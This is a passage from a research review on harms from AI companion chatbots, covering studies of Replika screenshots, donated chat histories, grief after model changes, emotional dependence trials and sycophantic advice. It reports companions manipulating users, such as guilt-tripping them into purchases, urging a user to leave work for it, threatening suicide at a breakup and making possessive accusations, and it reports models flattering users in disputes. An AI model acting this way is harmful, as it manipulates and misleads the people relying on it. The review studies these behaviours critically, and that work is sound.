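Zhang and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of how AI companions mistreat their users. They downloaded the public posts made from March 2017 to March 2023 on r/replika, the largest Reddit forum for Replika users, along with 40,243 images, mostly screenshots of conversations. Software extracted the text and used its position on the screen to tell the chatbot's messages from the user's. After discarding images without usable text, they had 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users, with each excerpt paired with what the user had written about it.

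Two researchers first tried to code a sample using outcomes from existing taxonomies, such as emotional harm and financial loss. They found no category for manipulation, sexual harassment or infidelity, so they coded behaviours instead, borrowing categories from research on how people mistreat each other in close relationships. They coded 2,000 excerpts by hand and found harmful behaviour in 454. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, coded the remaining 33,390. The final set contained 10,371 harmful excerpts, or 29.3% of the total. Zhang and colleagues sorted the behaviours into 13 types under six headings and calculated their shares from a slightly smaller total of 10,314.

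| Category | Share | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct (16.3%), antisocial behaviour (10%), physical aggression (8%) |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard (13.2%), control (6.2%), manipulation (3.5%), infidelity (3%) |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 18.7% | Not subdivided |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Verbal abuse (6.4%), biased opinion (3%) |
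| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Substance abuse (4.5%), self-harm and suicide (2.9%) |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Not subdivided |

Relational transgression means breaking the explicit or implicit rules of a relationship. The most common form is disregard, which means dismissing the user's feelings or needs. When one user asked to talk about feelings, the chatbot Replika said it would rather not. Control is openly coercive or domineering behaviour. When a user wondered whether to leave work early, Replika said yes, because the user wanted to spend more time with it. Manipulation is less open, such as making the user feel guilty or coaxing them into buying virtual jewellery. Infidelity includes any sign that the AI is romantically or sexually involved with someone else.

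AI companions on other services behave similarly. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study, a woman said that her companion had told her not to wear a certain dress to a party because it would attract attention. She also said that it talked of suicide when she wanted to end the relationship.

These categories describe what the chatbot did, so most entries are hazards that may or may not have led to harm. For example, the misinformation category includes a companion chatbot that described the French Open as a golf tournament, which probably harmed nobody. Zhang and colleagues call harm actual if the user reported it or reacted with fear, anger or sadness, and potential otherwise. Many posts included no reaction.

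The 29.3% figure also covers only screenshots that users chose to post, so it can't be read as the share of all Replika conversations that are harmful. People post what is funny, touching or alarming, and nobody knows how many uneventful conversations went unposted. Some users provoked the behaviour deliberately. In one popular challenge, they handed Replika a virtual gun or knife and shared its response. GPT-4o also seems to have found harm more readily than the researchers did. They found it in 22.7% of the sample they coded by hand, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

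The data also end on 14 March 2023, before most of today's companion models existed, and the last few weeks coincide with an uproar over changes to Replika.

Nguyen and colleagues avoided the screenshot problem by using chat histories that Replika and Character.AI users had donated, some as recent as August 2025. They found observable relational harm in 10.5% of 114 conversations. This figure doesn't measure prevalence either, because the donors were volunteers and the researchers excluded transcripts that were purely role-play, where Zhang's team had found much of the violence and sexual misconduct. Half of the histories with usable dates covered no more than a few hours, so the data could hardly capture eight months of evenings like the man's.

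Newer models can still misbehave in these ways. Liao and colleagues tested for Zhang's 13 behaviours and found that the average failure rate rose from 9.8% in one-turn conversations to 28.1% in seven-turn conversations. The simulated users were instructed to press for bad behaviour, so these figures show how companions respond to pressure, not how often ordinary users encounter such behaviour.

### Four roles a chatbot can play

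Zhang and colleagues also sorted the chatbot's part in each harmful exchange into four roles, based on initiation and involvement. Initiation is whether the chatbot or the user started the harmful behaviour. Involvement is direct if the chatbot carries out the behaviour or assists with it, and indirect if it encourages the behaviour or leaves it unchallenged.

| | Direct involvement | Indirect involvement |
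|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot initiates** | Perpetrator: Replika tells a user, unprovoked, "You're a failure" | Instigator: Replika brings cocaine into a role-play, and the user acts out an overdose |
| **User initiates** | Facilitator: a user wants to drink to excess, and Replika offers to help | Enabler: a user praises the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, and Replika says it loves him too |

The four roles are meant to help assign responsibility. Zhang and colleagues think developers are most responsible when the chatbot is a perpetrator. If it is an instigator, they look to design choices that prompt the behaviour. If it is a facilitator or enabler, that suggests the company failed to install adequate safeguards. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) has since adopted the four roles in a framework for AI that imitates people. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) focuses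 on lasting traits of a companion that could cause harm, rather than individual behaviours.

It is usually easy to judge from a transcript whether the AI initiated the harm, but harder to judge how involved it was. Zhang and colleagues count some verbal encouragement as facilitation, but encouragement also defines an enabler. Replika's offer to help someone get drunk could fit either category, since Replika cannot physically provide alcohol.

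The roles also assume that somebody started a harmful act. There may be no such act in the man's case, since each evening could have been harmless on its own. Calling the chatbot an enabler of his withdrawal would require treating an ordinary evening's conversation as harmful behaviour on his part.

### Infidelity by a chatbot

Zhang's list includes infidelity. One user felt betrayed after a companion described sexual activities with others and called them "worth it". The user wrote, "My Replika cheated on me and she liked it". The software had generated text about partners who did not exist.

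In another sense, every AI companion is always unfaithful, because the same model talks to huge numbers of people at once. *My Dataset of Love* (2025), a study of human-AI romance, recalls the film *Her*, in which an AI admits to being in love with 641 people besides the hero. Real users can know that their companion's model talks to many others and not mind. The Replika user, by contrast, felt real hurt over a fictional event in the story that user and companion were telling together.

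Whether such a story breaks a rule depends on what the user wants from the relationship. In the interviews for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), seven participants described one-to-one relationships with an AI partner, while ten embraced non-exclusive ones. Nine had several AI partners. If a companion mentioned a crush on somebody else, one of the seven might be hurt, while one of the ten might be amused. Yet Liao and colleagues mark a conversation as unsafe whenever the companion shows "infidelity". The five safest models did so in between 7.75% and 28.11% of the relevant tests. These figures measure how often the models broke a rule that suits some users, and the tests involved no human users who could have been hurt.

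Under the wider definition from Nguyen and colleagues, an AI companion's infidelity counts as relational harm when it hurts a user who expected exclusivity, because the distress arises from an event within the AI relationship. Under a narrower definition, which requires damage to a human relationship or to the capacity for one, it is ordinary psychological harm. Possessiveness may be a more serious problem than infidelity. One woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said that her companion accused her of being unfaithful and repeatedly made her explain herself. A person who learns to tolerate that from a chatbot might tolerate it from a partner, though nobody has shown that this happens.

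### Grief when a companion changes or disappears

Companies can alter or delete an AI companion whenever they like. In February 2023, Replika's owner removed erotic role-play, and companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) uses this as a natural experiment, comparing users before and after a change they had not chosen. It attributes users' reactions to identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion was no longer the same individual. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough*, the share of forum posts related to mental health rose fivefold, but only from 0.13% to 0.65%.

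*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey that asked Replika users to imagine losing various things. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed about losing their companion than about losing other favourites, such as a car or a game character. But they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and to mourn only a pet more. People are not always good at predicting their own feelings, but the difference between the two answers suggests that losing a companion causes more than the disappointment people feel when a favourite app gets worse.

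Something similar happened with a general-purpose chatbot. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users who thought of GPT-4o as a friend or therapist protested so strongly that the company temporarily restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model in 2026, which Bye and Kuhlmann say affected an estimated 800,000 users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) notes that there is little research on losing one model while the service continues. Smaller changes can unsettle people too. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, users reported that a companion's personality seemed to drift even when the model version stayed the same.

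Do and colleagues made the first comparison across many such events. They found 30 between February 2023 and May 2026, on 19 platforms.

| What the platform did | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew a companion, a model or the whole service | 11 | The Soulmate app closed |
| Cut the amount or persistence of interaction | 7 | Chai limited visible chat history to 14 days |
| Narrowed what users could talk about | 5 | Character.AI restricted romantic conversations for teenagers |
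| Changed the underlying model | 4 | A new Character.AI model made characters seem repetitive |
| Closed one channel of access | 2 | SpicyChat's iPhone app stopped working |
| Removed a feature | 1 | Replika dropped erotic role-play |

For 19 of these events, they collected about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used the period before each change, together with three unrelated forums, to estimate what users would have written without the change. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling all rose immediately after the changes. On several measures, the increases were larger when the change cut off the features people used to keep up the relationship.

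This is good evidence that communities become distressed, but it may overstate the typical effect. Unless a companion became completely inaccessible, Do and colleagues included an event only if a negative reaction to it had already been documented, so they left out changes that users took calmly. They also measured the tone of forums rather than the moods of individuals. If upset people post more after a shutdown and contented people post less, a forum's tone will become more negative than its members' moods do. Two weeks is also too short to show whether the grief lasts.

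People who do grieve face unusual circumstances. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) notes that the separation is sudden and affects all users at once. Other people often do not accept the loss as real, so mourners may hide their grief, which psychologists call disenfranchised grief. Bye and Kuhlmann object that companies and commentators made this worse in the case of GPT-4o by treating users' protests as proof of delusion or dangerous dependency, when many users were only saying that something had mattered to them.

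Grief of this kind fits the definition of relational harm better than infidelity does, because a particular relationship has ended or changed beyond recognition. It also best illustrates the asymmetry that worries Ifländer and colleagues, since a company can end the relationship for business reasons and only the user grieves. But it complicates their argument, because if attachment to a chatbot is harmful in itself, losing it should be a relief. They could answer that giving up a bad dependency also hurts, as quitting smoking does. That is true, so we cannot judge from the intensity of the grief whether the relationship was good for the person.

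A loss can also harm someone in one respect and benefit them overall. Suppose the man's chatbot closes in the ninth month. He is miserable for some weeks, and then he rings his brother. On the counterfactual account, the closure may have done him good on balance, though the misery was real. The same possibility arises when companies act to protect people, and a company that is right to end a relationship can still owe some care to the people in it. Safety or regulatory pressure led to 15 of the 30 events that Do and colleagues studied, including Character.AI's decision to bar under-18s from open-ended chat after a boy's death.

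Advance notice seems to help. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, warning people before ending an immersive interaction with an AI reduced their feelings of loss, particularly among those most attached. Knowing that a loss is permanent may also help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues closely read about 800 Reddit posts and found that people who thought a change was reversible tended to get stuck trying to undo it. One kept loading old conversations into the chatbot, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again". People who accepted the loss as permanent were more likely to look back on it and move on. Temporarily restoring a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, could therefore prolong distress for some users while relieving it for others.

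## Emotional dependence and when it becomes harmful

People who mourn a deleted AI companion depended on it in some way, but their grief does not show that they depended on it too much. To identify harmful dependence, researchers have to distinguish it from use, attachment and ordinary reliance.

Use means only talking to the system. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults, of whom 33% said they had turned to AI for company or comfort in the previous year, and 4% said they did so daily. Attachment is an emotional bond with the system, such that the user would miss it if it were gone. Emotional reliance is turning to the system for comfort or to manage one's feelings. Emotional overreliance is reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the person's autonomy.

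Each of these can occur without the next. Someone may use a chatbot to calm down after every bad day and still think of it as a tool. Someone else may be fond of a character but take her troubles to her sister. Attachment may form quickly. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 companion users an unfamiliar, generic chatbot, and by the third week their perceptions of it had moved close to their perceptions of their own companions.

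A man who uses a companion chatbot every night probably relies on it. To tell whether he relies on it too much, we would need to know more, such as whether he could stop, whether he still confides in anyone else, and whether he lets it make decisions for him.

### Why emotional reliance has no clear threshold

Nguyen and colleagues note that research on AI-assisted decisions has a fairly clear threshold for overreliance, which is accepting an output that is mistaken or damaging. For example, a doctor relies too much on an AI system if she accepts its report of a tumour on a scan that shows none. Experimenters can measure overreliance by planting errors in the output and counting how many people accept them.

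Nobody can mark a comforting reply right or wrong, such as a chatbot telling a widower that it is sorry for his loss. Measuring the amount of comfort doesn't help much either, since an hour every night might be too much for one person and vital support for another who cannot leave the house.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore consider whether the reliance is compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. This is an improvement on counting hours alone, because each quality gives a separate reason for concern. But all three come in degrees, and people accept some of them elsewhere, as when they confide only in a spouse or do whatever their doctor tells them. A person may also rely exclusively on a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to, in which case the chatbot did not cause their isolation. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that labels like these can build in assumptions about how people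 ought to seek support.

It is better to define overreliance and harm separately and then find out how often they occur together. Calling reliance excessive whenever it leaves the person worse off would supply a threshold, but it would also make "overreliance causes harm" true by definition, and nobody could use overreliance as an early warning of harm.

### Signs of overreliance in donated conversations

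Nguyen and colleagues do this with their Taxonomy of Relational Risks. One part lists 14 behaviours relevant to overreliance, drawn from 44 papers. The other lists the 35 relational harms, drawn from 69 papers on relationships among people and between people and AI. The researchers applied both lists to the 114 donated transcripts, from 110 adults who had taken part in Hwang's survey. Three to five annotators coded each transcript separately, then reviewed one another's labels and kept those that a majority supported.

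| Behaviour | Instances | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | 608 | 35 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 |
| Depending on it for comfort or closeness | 178 | 16 |
| Deferring to it on emotional judgements | 87 | 13 |
| Distress when it drops its expected role | 42 | 8 |
| Taking on emotions from its replies | 32 | 9 |
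| Distress about losing it or seeing it change | 27 | 2 |
| Making it part of one's identity | 26 | 3 |
| Hurt after a conflict with it | 24 | 6 |
| Claiming that only it understands or helps | 16 | 5 |
| Feeling less alone because of it | 7 | 4 |
| Feeling less need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 |
| Returning compulsively despite trying to stop | 1 | 1 |

At least one of these behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of the 12,726 user messages. Five transcripts contained about 61% of the messages coded as overreliance, while the median among the 72 was four such messages.

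The figure of 63.2% is not the share of users who overrely. The two most common behaviours, sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a companion, make up 62% of all instances, and neither is compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing in itself. The four codes that match those qualities most directly (compulsive return, exclusivity claims, less need for other people, and emotional deference) together account for 109 of 1,711 instances, or about 6%. Nguyen and colleagues say that no single behaviour establishes overreliance, but some of the warning signs they list are odd. One is feeling less alone, which other researchers measure as a benefit.

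Harms were much rarer, appearing in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

| Level | Most frequent harms | Harms that never occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Individual (20 codes) | Negative emotions (37), anger (14), distress (9), sadness (7) | Privacy violation, resignation, depression, feeling unworthy of attention, poorer emotional adjustment, impaired memory, physical adversity |
| Two-party relationship (10 codes) | Dependency (19), attachment that causes distress or other problems (5) | Feeling less authentic, lower commitment |
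| Social network (5 codes) | Divorce (1) | Exclusion, isolation, damage to social networks, social adversity |

"Negative emotions" is the largest category partly because its definition is so broad, ranging from boredom to fear and including anger and sadness, which also have their own codes. The 13 codes that never occurred include isolation, the harm that critics of companion chatbots may fear most. But isolation appears in a transcript only if the user mentions it, and the man in our example might never type that he has stopped seeing his brother. Its absence from 114 transcripts is therefore weak evidence that isolation is uncommon.

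Some of the harms that Nguyen and colleagues recorded are debatable. One woman asked a dating coach chatbot about her own infidelity. It urged her to change, and she said that talking about her cheating always made her want to cry. The annotators recorded sadness, but guilt may be a fitting response to infidelity, and she might be better off for facing it. Another user found a companion chatbot so comforting that they realised how lonely they had been before. The conversation made the loneliness more painful but did not necessarily make the user lonelier, and noticing it could be the first step towards addressing it.

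### Why co-occurrence does not show cause

Treating the AI as a genuine companion coincided with a harm 27 times, more than any other behaviour. Sharing private life did so 26 times, emotional dependence 25, trust in the AI's advice 21 and deference 20. Common behaviours will coincide with harms more often simply because they are common, so these counts don't show which behaviours are most dangerous.

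Something else could also cause both the reliance on a chatbot and the distress. A man whose wife has just left him may be miserable and seek comfort from a chatbot, even if the chatbot does him no harm. The definition of relational harm excludes misery that the AI neither caused nor worsened, but the annotators had to judge from the text whether it had done either. Distress could also increase reliance, if an upsetting exchange makes a user seek more reassurance.

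Some of the overlap between emotional dependence and harm comes from the definitions. The taxonomy lists dependence as both a behaviour ("emotional dependence") and a harm ("dependency"), so a user who keeps coming back for comfort can receive both labels for doing one thing. Of the 25 times emotional dependence coincided with a harm, 11 involved the dependency label. We can learn very little from those 11 pairings about what dependence does to people.

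The close reading also covered only the 12 transcripts that contained harm, each from a different person. At least 60 of the 72 transcripts with signs of overreliance contained no recorded harm. To learn which combinations of behaviour are dangerous, researchers would have to compare those 60 with the 12, and preferably follow the users over time.

Even a convincing causal link might not show whether the relationship was harmful overall. One participant told her companion that it had saved her and helped keep her alive. She also felt guilty about not making enough time for it, and hurt when it seemed less interested in her. The annotators coded distress and sadness, which were real, but a taxonomy of risks doesn't record what she gained.

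### Detecting overreliance automatically

A company might want to detect overreliance before it does damage. Nguyen and colleagues tested three open-weight language models as detectors, and at least one setup met their standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours. No setup detected a single instance of the other two, compulsive return and feeling less need for other people, which were the rarest in the data and are among the most worrying.

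The good results come from test sets with one genuine case for every four other messages. Genuine cases are much rarer in real conversations, so a smaller share of a detector's flags would be correct. A hypothetical detector for exclusivity claims might have 90% precision (90% of its flags are correct) and 90% recall (it finds 90% of the genuine cases) on such a test set.

1. In a test with 100 genuine claims and 400 other messages, it finds 90 of the claims. Since 90% of its flags are correct, it must also raise 10 false alarms. It therefore wrongly flags 10 of the 400 other messages, or 2.5%.
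2. In the full set of 12,726 user messages, only 16 are genuine exclusivity claims. The detector finds about 14 of them.
3. It also wrongly flags 2.5% of the other 12,710 messages, which is about 318.
4. Only 14 of roughly 332 flags are correct, so its precision is about 4%.

This may slightly understate the detector's precision, because half the negative examples in the tests were hard ones that showed some other overreliance behaviour. If all the false alarms came from messages like those, which are uncommon in the full set, there would be about 61 false alarms and precision would be about 19%, so four flags in five would still be wrong. The same detector would be much more precise for a common behaviour such as sharing private life, which has 608 instances. Precision would then be about 64% on the original assumption, but that behaviour is seldom a reason to intervene.

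Looking for repeated flags over several weeks could help, but a detector may also repeat its errors, such as misreading the same user's sense of humour every night. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their precision figures do not carry over to real use, and argue that a company should need stronger evidence for more intrusive responses. Mistakenly asking a question that invites the user to think does little harm. Cutting someone off from a companion they find supportive could itself do harm, and they would not do it on the basis of a detector alone.

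### Trials of what causes dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment, in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of the assigned conditions significantly affected loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the AI, or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more, whatever their condition, had consistently worse outcomes.

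Only the first result comes from randomisation. Fang and colleagues did not assign people to heavy or light use, so the heavy users may already have been lonelier or more prone to dependence. The null result comes from comparing kinds of chatbot and conversation. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined this trial with data from ordinary use. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), they ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. They compared very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with randomly chosen ones. A small group of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional content. Very heavy use was correlated with signs of emotional dependence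 and less perceived contact with people. But the two groups gave broadly similar survey answers, and only a minority in either considered ChatGPT a friend.

Phang and colleagues also report that voice users in the trial had better emotional well-being after adjusting for time spent using the chatbot. This result is hard to interpret because participants chose how long to talk after being assigned a voice or text version, and adjusting for that choice loses part of the benefit of randomisation. The null result from Fang and colleagues is safer to rely on.

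Kirk and colleagues did find effects, possibly because they varied the chatbot's manner more sharply and had twice as many participants. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight language model, by using a steering vector to adjust its internal activations. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm, talked about itself and showed interest in a relationship. They randomly assigned each of the 2,028 adults to one version, and to either emotional or political topics, for short conversations every weekday over four weeks.

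People with the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and about 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. These versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at first, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. Attachment was highest with the moderately warm model, while the most insistent version put people off. Most models released in 2025 were closer to that moderate setting than to either extreme.

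Psychologists distinguish wanting something from liking it, and a growing gap between the two is one mark of addiction. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. About one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Among people who had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional conversations, it was one additional person for every 11.

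The paper calls these figures the "number needed to harm", but the pattern is a hazard, not a harm. The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The study measured wanting by participants' sadness when conversations ended, which rose mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Some of that sadness could be ordinary regret at losing something familiar.

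The same trial found one small difference in health. After a month, people who discussed emotional topics with the AI had worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). Compared with 1,506 people in a separate study who talked to the AI only once, the political group had improved and the emotional group had not changed. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of conversations that would have been more beneficial, though they did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

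Companion chatbots are not necessarily more habit-forming than other phone activities. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that, four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

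These trials recruited broad samples, but serious dependence seems to be concentrated in a few people. If one user in 200 became severely dependent, the trial by Fang and colleagues would include about five such users, spread across nine combinations of voice and topic, and they would hardly change the averages. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, accordingly describes dependency as documented in some subgroups but not yet quantified as a causal effect on the population.

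### Relief from loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) also provides experimental evidence that companions help. Participants talked to a chatbot every day for a week and rated their loneliness before and after each session. Their ratings fell by about 7.6 points from an average of about 37, and people underestimated how much the chatbot would help. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in the control group, which had no chatbot sessions. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may themselves have felt caring. The gradual improvement is therefore hard to attribute to the chatbot, but the drop within each session is better evidence of immediate relief.

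Lasting relief from loneliness is harder to find. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students each spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam did no better than the journal on loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after journaling.

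Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of warmth does not explain the result. Students were more likely to return the care when talking to a person, and the lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that giving support matters as much as receiving it. The researchers say the trial does not show that chatbots are harmful. They point out that students are surrounded by potential friends, and a chatbot companion might do more for isolated people, such as some of the elderly.

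The two trials are compatible if a conversation with a chatbot eases loneliness for the evening but does not change the circumstances that cause it. Kirk and colleagues saw a similar pattern in mood, which improved after conversations with the warmer models, but by less as the month went on. Relief that lasts only an evening is still worth having, but it becomes a problem if it stops the person from looking for something that would last. The two loneliness trials, at a week or two, were too short to test whether this happens.

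Surveys give some support to the idea that isolated people benefit most from AI companionship. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with greater well-being, most strongly among the loneliest. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that people who used AI for companionship were less lonely than non-users, especially if they had few human connections. Among the users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether dependence made people lonelier or lonelier people became more dependent.

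Systems built for a specific purpose have stronger results. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, people who used a wellness app called Flourish became more resilient and felt a stronger sense of belonging, while a control group stayed roughly the same. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* covers a Dartmouth trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot whose users had a clinically significant fall in symptoms. They used it on 24 days of the month on average. They would count as heavy users by hours or days of use, yet they were getting better. But Therabot was designed for treatment, so its success is poor evidence about AI companions designed for entertainment.

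### Whether AI displaces human company

Even harmless conversations with a chatbot may take time and attention away from other people. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so and to use them more for companionship. In the second survey, those who were more involved with the chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

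One would expect this pattern if companions displaced human company, and a year is much longer than any of the trials lasted. But the links were weak, and involvement at the start had no direct link to later well-being. The surveyors also measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, in the second survey, so a user who turned to a chatbot because friends had moved away might show the same pattern.

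Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using it. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, about enough to move a typical person from the 50th to the 46th percentile for loneliness. That group also met more people in person, with no significant change in how long they worked. Two weeks after the block ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the control group.

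Surprisingly, these people hardly used ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversation topics. Some said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. If practical help from AI removes small reasons to talk to people, it can leave someone lonelier even without emotional reliance, and a detector for overreliance would find nothing in those conversations.

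The size of the effect is uncertain. Participants knew whether they were giving up AI for two weeks, and those who were may have expected to benefit. Only 74% of the control group finished the study, compared with 86% of the two-week group, and about a fifth of the two-week finishers broke the rules at least once. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in mood or general well-being. When they asked the two-week group about their social lives, 42% of the answers described little or no change, almost the same share as described an improvement.

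Chatbots might also change how people experience human company. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The finding in the title supports the worry that a chatbot that always agrees makes other people harder to tolerate. But the finding concerns how human interaction feels and does not show that anyone became worse at it.

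Guingrich and Graziano found no overall effect on social health or relationships after three weeks of using Replika. Participants who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends, but the scale measured only the size of the impact, not whether it was helpful or harmful.

None of these experiments resembles the man's eight months. The Therabot trial followed people for eight weeks, but they were using a treatment. The trials of companions and general-purpose chatbots lasted about four weeks at most, and the participants in the one that took AI away had mostly wanted help with their work. Researchers could test this more closely by asking long-term companion users to stop for a few months and recording whether they got in touch with their families.

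## Harm to people around the user

A third party is a person affected by an AI system who is not its user in the interaction concerned. The man's brother, who has never opened the app, is a third party if he has lost a relationship he valued because of the chatbot. Ifländer and colleagues treat harm to third parties as a separate category because it falls on people who did not choose the AI relationship, and a framework that examines only the user will miss it. Unlike the societal harm Smuha describes, harm to third parties affects particular people, such as a wife or a brother.

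An AI system can contribute to harm to people around the user in three ways. A chatbot may take the user's side in a conflict, leading the user to treat the other person worse. The user may give the chatbot time and attention that family and friends used to get. Or the user may deliberately use AI to harm a partner or relative. In each case, the harm results from something the user does or stops doing, so it is hard to decide how much of it to attribute to the system.

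### Advice that takes the user's side

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel usually gives only their own side. A sycophantic model, one that tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of good advice, will endorse that side. Stanford (2026) describes a user who asked whether they were wrong to tell their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed when they weren't. The model answered that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to stem from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

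*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

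They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from such posts and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. One experiment also varied the tone of the reply, and the other varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable.

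| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophancy on feeling "in the right" | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying tone | 804 | +2.07 points (about 62%) | −1.34 points (about 28%) |
| Imagined dispute, varying supposed author | 801 | +1.55 points (about 43%) | −1.04 points (about 21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 points (about 25%) | −0.49 points (about 10%) |

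All the ratings used seven-point scales. A warm tone did not significantly affect either outcome. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint measures willingness to repair as an intention, combining three statements: that participants should apologise, do something to make things better, and change certain aspects of themselves. Nobody checked whether participants later apologised, or asked the other people in the conflicts how things had turned out. The closest measure of behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in an imagined dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one, but apologising to an imaginary person takes little effort.

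The experiments also had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may have arisen because criticism made people more willing to apologise, rather than because flattery made them less willing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Ibrahim and colleagues, reports a separate study of 1,099 people that did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot had not made users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Both results can be true, since blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, but the second should make us less confident that ordinary flattery turns users against other people.

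Becoming less willing to apologise is a change for the worse only if an apology is due. In the imagined disputes, participants took the role of someone a crowd had already judged to be in the wrong. In the live chats, they discussed their own conflicts. The researchers had deliberately limited these to ambiguous kinds, and no outsider judged who was right, so some participants may not have owed anyone an apology.

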